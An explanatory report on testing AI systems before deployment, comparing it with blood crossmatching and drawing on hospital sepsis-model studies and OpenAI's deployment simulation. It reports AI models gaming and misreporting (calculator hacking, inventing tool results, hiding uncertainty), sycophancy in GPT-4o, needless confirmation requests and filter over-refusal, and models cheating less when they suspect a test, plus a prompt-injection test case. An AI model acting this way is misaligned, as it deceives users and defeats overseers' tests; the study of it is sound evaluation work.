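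A tester could start the hazard battery from the six categories that Zhou (2026) proposes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse. The test cases should be unusually likely to expose a problem, as the reagent cells in an antibody screen are. One case might be a document with a hidden instruction to reveal private files.

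Cases chosen to provoke problems can save a great deal of testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts, assuming that an unsafe system gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. But testers still need a particular hospital's ordinary cases to estimate how often problems will arise there, because hard cases can't show that.

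### Why a benchmark score is not a crossmatch

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. Its problems, instructions and scoring rules usually differ from those the system will meet in use. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that tops the coding benchmarks but keeps breaking a financial company's formatting rules. They recommend using benchmarks to choose a model and local evaluation to decide whether it is ready. They work for a technology consultancy, so they have a commercial interest in local evaluation, but evidence from hospitals supports their argument.

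A team at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4 to write discharge summaries. The model refused some requests because the service's default content filter blocked language it classed as violent, which notes about injuries can easily contain. The team had to install a custom filter, as Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The notes were ordinary and the filter worked as designed, so the fault appeared only when the filter processed the notes.

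*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung complications around surgery. Only nine tested a model on data from another institution. Hospitals record some important inputs, such as estimated blood loss, differently, so a model that depends on them may do worse at a new hospital.

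### The pass rule

The test would estimate how often a specific version of the system produces unacceptable outcomes on tasks drawn from its deployment environment, with that environment's instructions, tools and permissions. The tester can't observe this rate directly, so they run a sample of cases, count the failures and calculate an upper confidence limit. The 95% upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a sample of that size would still produce that many failures or fewer at least 5% of the time.

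The pairing passes if this limit is below a threshold fixed beforehand. A pairing whose true rate is at or above the threshold then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

That guarantee depends on how people run the test. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can always find one that the system meets. If a vendor submits 20 unacceptable versions, one may well pass by luck. A vendor who adjusts the instructions after a failure needs fresh cases for the next attempt. *READY or Not* (2026) used the right order in its test of clinical AI systems, choosing settings on one set of cases and freezing them before evaluating 375 others.

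The definition of failure needs the same care. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that misreading a letter in a paragraph matters far less than reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, and therefore sets separate limits for critical errors so that a good average cannot hide them.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the system handles n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

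(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there are more than 30 patients. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no failures.

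A good system can easily fail once in 3,000 cases, and a test that demands a perfect record would then reject it. The tester can allow a few failures if the sample is larger. The table gives approximate figures for a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
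| 5 | 10,500 | 86% |

A system with a third of the permitted failure rate would fail the zero-failure test more often than not. Looser limits require far fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The cases must also be independent, which ten letters about the same patient are not. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, but to only 90 prompts, so its results provide much more information about those prompts than about the next one a user might type.

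Finding no failures is also weak evidence if nobody looked hard for them. The upper limit is a cautious bound, so no failures in 100 cases doesn't mean that the system fails 3% of the time.

For very rare disasters, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean cases, more than most sites could collect or check. Sites therefore have to rely mainly on the hazard battery, restricted permissions and other safeguards against these disasters.

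### Replay, silent trial and sandbox

In a replay, the tester gives the system recorded cases from the site and checks what it produces. This is quick and harmless, and OpenAI does something similar with recent conversations before releasing a model. Replay works best when the system produces one output from a finished record. In a conversation, if the system's first answer differs from the recorded one, the user might have asked something else next, and the recording can't show what. Old cases may also differ from current ones.

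In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while nobody acts on its outputs. The tester can see whether the system handles late test results, half-written notes and interruptions in the data feed. The trial doesn't show how people would react to the outputs, such as whether a busy doctor would notice a mistake or accept it.

A sandbox is a closed copy of the working environment, with duplicates of the real tools. It suits systems that take actions such as booking appointments or changing records, because the tester can let them make mistakes without hurting anyone. But the copies may have different permissions or cleaner data than the originals, no colleagues are changing the same records, and the system may detect that it is being tested.

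A site can combine these methods by starting with a replay and then running a silent trial. None of them shows whether the system is worth having. In *A Simulation-First Approach to AI Development*, Farrington (2025) suggests first modeling the surrounding process to find out whether even a good system would bring the intended benefit.

### An example: discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads a patient's notes and drafts the discharge letter, which a doctor then edits and signs. This hospital and its figures are invented, but a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, has run a similar replay. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 letters by doctors with drafts from a GPT-4o tool built into the hospital's record system. Reviewers did not know which were written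 by doctors.

The hospital draws a random sample of 400 recent discharges, one per patient. It gives the assistant only the notes that existed when the doctor began the letter, and removes the doctor's own summary. The sample comes from all discharges because patients with finished letters may not be typical. In the Groningen week, 1,065 patients went home but only 300 had a finished letter. The sample must also be large enough to estimate the refusal rate precisely. The Imperial team kept nine cases for its final test, and doctors declined to sign one of the nine summaries, so the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate ran from 2% to 43%.

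A draft fails if relying on it could lead to wrong treatment or missed care, for example because it omits or invents a medicine, gives a wrong dose, or leaves out a follow-up appointment. Clumsy wording doesn't count as a failure. Two doctors check each draft against the full record, and a third settles disagreements. The Groningen reviewers reported no invented information, but they did not have the full record and could have missed a plausible invention.

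Reviewers should look especially carefully for omissions. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoned patients, GPT-5.1's records averaged 1.45 omissions and doctors' records averaged 0.68, while rates of fabrication were similar.

The result can depend on how failure is defined. If a draft fails only when both Groningen reviewers distrust it, nine of the 292 AI drafts failed, which gives an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate. If one reviewer's distrust is enough, 43 drafts failed and the limit rises to about 19%. For the doctors' letters, the corresponding counts were zero and 13.

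The obvious standard for setting the assistant's threshold is the error rate in the hospital's current letters, which the hospital has to measure itself because published rates vary too much. *Medication Discrepancies in Discharge Summaries and Associated Risk Factors for Elderly Patients* cites studies that found medication errors in roughly 10% to 40% of discharge documents. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* found errors in only 2% at a London hospital where pharmacists wrote the discharge prescriptions. The hospital scores a sample of its own doctors' letters by the same definition, finds that 4% fail, and sets the assistant's threshold at 2%.

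The hospital chooses the stricter threshold because it doesn't yet know how carefully its doctors will read the drafts. One could defend a looser threshold, since a doctor will check every draft. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system for skin checks should outperform dermatologists if it replaces them, but may need less accuracy if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

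With 400 letters and a 2% threshold, the assistant can pass with up to three failures. The reviewers find two. One draft left out a blood thinner that a doctor had restarted on the last day, and the other listed a scan that had been canceled. The observed failure rate is 0.5% and the upper limit is about 1.6%, so the pairing passes.

Only 12 of the letters concerned children. None failed, but with so few cases the upper limit on the failure rate is 22%. The hospital leaves the children's wards out until it has tested more of their letters. If none fail, 149 letters will be enough.

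**The conditions.** A tag ties a unit of blood to one patient, and the pass should tie the assistant to the pairing that the hospital tested:

- **Version:** the model, software release, settings and exact instructions.
- **Access:** the assistant may read the listed types of notes and save a draft. It may not send letters or change prescriptions.
- **Patients:** adults in the departments that the sample covered.
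- **Use:** a doctor checks each draft against the record before signing it.
- **Evidence:** two failures in 400 letters, an upper limit of 1.6%, a threshold of 2%, the definition of failure and the dates of the sample.
- **Validity:** the pass lapses on a stated date, or earlier if the version, access or use changes.

The requirement that a doctor check each draft is essential. At 1,000 discharges a week, a failure rate of 1.6% would mean 16 dangerous drafts a week. The replay tested only the drafts, so it cannot show how many of the 16 the doctors would catch.

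The hospital may also need the vendor's help to enforce the first condition. In Groningen, the company that supplied the record system chose and maintained the model, and the hospital's researchers could not replace it or change its instructions. A hospital in that position can keep its pass valid only if the vendor announces changes in advance.

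## How well do such tests predict what an AI system does after release?

Passing an AI system means predicting how it will behave after release. In the invented example, the hospital passed its discharge-letter assistant because it expected fewer than 2% of future drafts to be dangerous, a prediction that can be checked only against later letters. Few developers or hospitals have published such a check. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has done so for several models by replaying real conversations and comparing the results with what each model did after release. Most of the other evidence comes from hospitals that tried out AI on their own patients, especially software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

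### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the live product.
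3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for an AI grader. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out corporate accounts, other companies' software built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

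The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. An OpenAI model did the grading both before and after release, so if it tended to miss some kind of misbehavior, both figures would be too low and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

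The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses difficult prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on these for launch decisions, and they cover nine of the 20 categories. The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

### How close the forecasts came

Nine categories of misbehavior over three releases make 27 cases in which to predict whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

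That comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. Those prompts never drew extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change and were counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's extremism forecasts were also shaky, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. The simulation still looks better at predicting the direction of change, and across all 20 categories it got 84% of the larger changes right.

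The forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. On a logarithmic scale, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds because the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and a method can score well just by ranking extremism as rare and made-up facts as common, which is already clear from the last release's rates.

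The results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. These are some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Last release | Forecast | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
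| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The false reports about tools tripled, which the simulation predicted almost exactly and an assumption of no change would have missed. Over all 20 categories, though, the simulation was no better than assuming no change. It came closer in 11, but its average score was slightly worse. Based on the published category figures, the median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5-fold for both methods.

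Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, coming closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But those are by definition the categories where that assumption fails, and nobody knows before release which they will be. In the other nine, the simulation came closer in only three. The best argument for the simulation is that it can reveal a change before release, which an assumption of no change never can. A developer could start from last release's rates and investigate any category where the simulation departs widely from them.

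The forecasts were also made less fully in advance than "preregistered" suggests. The team filed them on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, then improved the method and filed new ones on April 20, after the release but before it had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team corrected two errors, both of which had favored its method. The March forecasts did not beat either rival by a statistically convincing margin. The corrected forecasts did beat one rival, the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers decline to call that result confirmatory. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

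### Calculator hacking

The largest miss involved a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

When the researchers retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found calculator hacking, which nobody had been tracking at the time. Difficult prompts collected from past failures would hardly have revealed it. But it was the only new misbehavior in the period, and a fairly common one, so we can infer little from it about how often the audit would catch others.

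For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate rose to 35.2.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and the users were the same as in the live product, so any remaining gap had to come from the test environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to old conversations with its replies to new ones, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked. The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect test environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

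The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since changed that software. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search run in April returns different pages from one run in March.

Before testing a new system, a hospital or other site could run the test on the system it already uses and see whether the result matches that system's known failure rate. Blood banks add IgG-coated cells to a negative antiglobulin test for the same reason, to check that the test itself works.

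Changes in users' requests mattered less, but the rate being forecast was unstable. For a typical category, it varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Only the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

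They also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. This comes close to a direct test of whether local data is worth collecting. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT data, but they still identified the better of two models 64% of the time. So local data helped, though some of the gap may be due to WildChat's age rather than its source.

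### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation was real or a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

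| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Almost as many of the standard ability tests, 98.9% to 100%, were judged to be tests. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The 26.8% figure should be read with some caution because nearly all of it comes from one test about sabotage, and eight of the 15 tests for scheming produced no such remarks.

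This is strong evidence that replayed chats look real to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a simulation before release, a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a change of style might be a clue that the chat is a replay. A more capable model might also notice subtler differences.

### Systems that use tools

A chatbot's reply can be tested on its own, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent.

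The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids: the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

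When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior roughly matched the real ones. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the simulated environment was realistic. The study also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it doesn't report whether it did. The sample was also favorable, because it included only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code. A hospital that wants to test an appointment-booking agent this way would need to have kept good logs.

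### Failures too rare to show up

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, and the developer tests it on 1 million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the product then handles 10 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about once a day. If the failure does turn up once in the test, the estimated rate will be ten times too high.

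If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the rule of three gives a sample of 30 million for a 95% chance of including it. Recognizing it as a new kind of misbehavior would take far more. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit reliably detects a new kind once it has appeared ten times. To be nearly sure of getting ten cases, they need a sample large enough to expect about 20, which for this failure is 200 million conversations.

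Testers can find a rare failure more easily if they know which subject it occurs in. If it happens only in conversations about laboratory chemistry, and these make up 1% of the total, then 1 million chemistry conversations should contain about ten failures. The tester can then divide the failure rate in those conversations by 100 to get the overall rate. But this depends on guessing the right subject. It also can't help with a failure that involves a new ability, because nobody in the old conversations asked the model to use it.

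### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of local testing partly from a sepsis model that many of them had adopted without testing it locally. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals used it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. At the study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had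 sepsis.

One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas his team used a definition it considered more meaningful to hospitals and patients. Epic had not miscalculated, but its test showed that the model could predict something doctors did not particularly need to know.

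Another flaw was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor already suspected an infection. When a later study counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some hospitals found much better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across the published tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covered five of Epic's models, not only the one for sepsis, and found that they generally performed worse in hospitals than Epic had reported, with wide variation.

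### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each customer can train on its own patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems just after they switched to the new version. All four had trained it locally, and the old version kept running in the background for comparison.

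The new version of Epic's model performed better than the old one at all four sites. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right. But the sites still needed very different settings.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department |
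|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have missed many more cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at 14. Neither could have worked out which threshold to use from a general figure for the model's accuracy.

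Wong and colleagues think the model works best on patients who arrive with an infection, and less well on complicated patients who develop one in the hospital. Local routines also affect how many cases it catches. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases developed in that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there. At Emory, the exclusion affected 10% of cases.

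One weakness of the study is that it tested a system already in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, the alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Sepsis cases did not rise after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small, but the old version had been triggering alerts at all four sites for years, so the earlier count may have been inflated too.

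### Silent trials

A silent trial avoids this problem because the scores are stored where clinicians can't see them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, before the group decided whether to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model. The researchers trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, over 198,494 encounters.

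The AUROC was 0.89, slightly above Epic's own range, and it held steady through the trial. That result alone might have persuaded an administrator to approve the system, but the researchers also estimated how its alerts would affect staff. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 42,000. About 4,800 of those patients had sepsis and 37,000 did not, and the model would still have missed about 1,000 cases. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. At least half the alerts were false at every threshold, including the strictest.

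The trial also showed where the model would be most useful. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where it rated nearly every patient as ill. Patients admitted through the emergency department needed a threshold twice as high as the one for all patients combined.

The researchers scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under one and 0.94 under another, and the share of alerts that were correct ranged from about 6% to 11%. A hospital that chooses a definition only after the trial could pick the one that makes the model look best.

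Some models do perform well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke Health in North Carolina at the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Over about 205,000 encounters, they found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 at the four sites. That fits the pattern in the Epic studies, since sepsis seems easiest to predict in emergency departments. The local test made little difference, but Summa could not have known that in advance.

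Even a test on a hospital's own old records can overestimate how well a model will perform. Among the models for lung complications that Lee and colleagues reviewed, two that researchers tried on later patients did markedly worse than they had on the original data. This is a reason to follow a replay with a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a good example. Over six months, a children's hospital in London predicted how long 1,052 heart patients would stay and hid the predictions from staff. If staff had seen the predictions, they might have planned discharges to match.

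Local testing sometimes leads to repairs. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project that retrained a tool for measuring heart ultrasound images on data from 3,226 people. The retrained tool gave more consistent results than the original tool or expert readers. The review also reports growing calls to test models at every site before use, because even a model that has passed at one outside hospital may fail at the next.

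Researchers have no standard way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarizes an international review that found huge differences in how they conduct these trials and what they measure. Two hospitals can therefore both report that a system passed its silent trial and mean different things.

### What a pass has been shown to predict

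The evidence best supports trusting a pass for failures that are fairly common, that a grader can recognize in a single output, and that the test environment reproduces faithfully. For these, OpenAI's forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. In the hospital studies, a local test indicated the number of false alarms much better than the vendor's general figures could. The hospital evidence is less direct, however, because Mass General Brigham tested before use and the other four health systems tested after use began, so neither study compares a silent trial with results at the same site once the alerts were live.

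Even a typical prediction error could change whether the assistant passes. The invented hospital's upper limit of 1.6% allows only for bad luck in drawing the sample of letters and assumes that the test and the live system behave alike. If the live failure rate were 1.5 times the measured rate, as in a typical OpenAI forecast, the limit would rise to 2.4%, above the 2% threshold, and the assistant would fail. A site should either leave room for this error or measure it first by replaying its current system.

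A clean result on ordinary cases is almost no evidence that an AI system won't cause a rare disaster, and there is only one known case of such tests predicting a new kind of misbehavior. Both kinds of failure call for tests that deliberately try to provoke them, as OpenAI also concludes.

A pass also doesn't show that patients will benefit. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that once a model triggers alerts, it becomes part of a treatment, and hospitals have to test the treatment as a whole. If doctors nearly always agree with the model, they may be relying on it sensibly, or they may have stopped checking its output.

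Evidence on patients' outcomes is thin. At one hospital, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts from Epic's first version, which did so badly in Michigan. Dutta and colleagues are skeptical because the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate by itself. But the result could be partly real if a mediocre alert made staff more watchful. Conversely, more accurate software could do no good if nobody acts on it. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness.

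## Where does the comparison between blood and AI fail?

A crossmatch can predict what will happen in the patient because incompatibility between red cells and plasma has a known mechanism that the test can make visible, red cells cannot detect that they are being tested, and the blood in a correctly labeled tube comes from the patient. Two other facts determine how much harm a wrong result does: each unit goes to one patient, and nobody can remove it once it has been transfused. AI systems differ from blood on all five points, although the ability to withdraw an AI system makes it safer to try.

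### An open list of failures

Every incompatibility that a crossmatch tests for is an antibody binding to an antigen. The antiglobulin reagent can reveal this binding before anyone knows which antibody is responsible, as it did with anti-Wra in 2015.

AI testers have no such reagent. They mostly find the kinds of failure they have decided to look for, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release:

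| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test sets | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
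| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written standards for its models already discouraged it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The company trusted the good numbers over a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

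The user trial is the most relevant to the idea of a compatibility test, because it ran the actual new version with real users on their own tasks. It still missed the sycophancy, because it recorded whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. That preference had probably also helped cause the problem, since the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

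Laboratories made a comparable mistake before 1945, when technicians looked for clumps that IgG did not produce.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment, and it planned to try some updates on volunteers first. The new tests will catch more sycophancy, but they won't catch other problems that nobody thought to test for. Letting testers' concerns stop a launch is probably more valuable, because an experienced person can object to a problem that has no test.

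Keeping the task narrow is the best response to this difficulty. A discharge letter can go wrong in many ways, but a doctor who compares it with the patient's record will recognize most of them without a checklist. Automated audits also partly help, as OpenAI's did when it found calculator hacking that nobody was tracking. Neither approach would help much with a chatbot that people consult about their marriages, since there is no record to check its advice against and the harm may appear only over weeks.

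### A model may notice the test

Blood has no equivalent of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI models, warns that this awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and expects more capable models to be better at hiding it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that models are getting harder to oversee. Its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws partly on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

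The 96% figure measures suspicion, and suspicion alone does not make a test misleading. Two more facts are needed: how often the model suspects a test during real use, and how much its behavior changes when it does. If suspicion has the same effect wherever it arises, and the test cases otherwise resemble the real ones, then:

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (t − u) × (n − s)

Here t is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and u is the share of real cases in which it does. The model's failure rate is s when it suspects a test and n when it doesn't. If the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (t = u), or fails equally often whether or not it suspects one (n = s), the right-hand side is zero and the test is unbiased.

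Evidence about the change in behavior is thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how often two Claude models cheated on a task designed to tempt them, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. It reduced the newer Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

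Suppose each model suspected a test in 96% of test cases and 5% of real ones. Fable 5.2 would then cheat in about 8% of test cases and 33% of real ones, so the test would understate its cheating rate fourfold. Fable 5.1 would cheat in about 53% of test cases and 57% of real ones, so its test result would be nearly right, even though both models suspected tests equally often.

The suspicion rates in this calculation come from a different test and an assumption, and peralice calls the experiment, which took a couple of days and used a single task, very tentative. Telling a model that someone is measuring its behavior may also act as a hint to behave, which would make the effect larger than that of a suspicion the model forms on its own. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low cheating rates on obvious traps do not show that it had stopped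 cheating.

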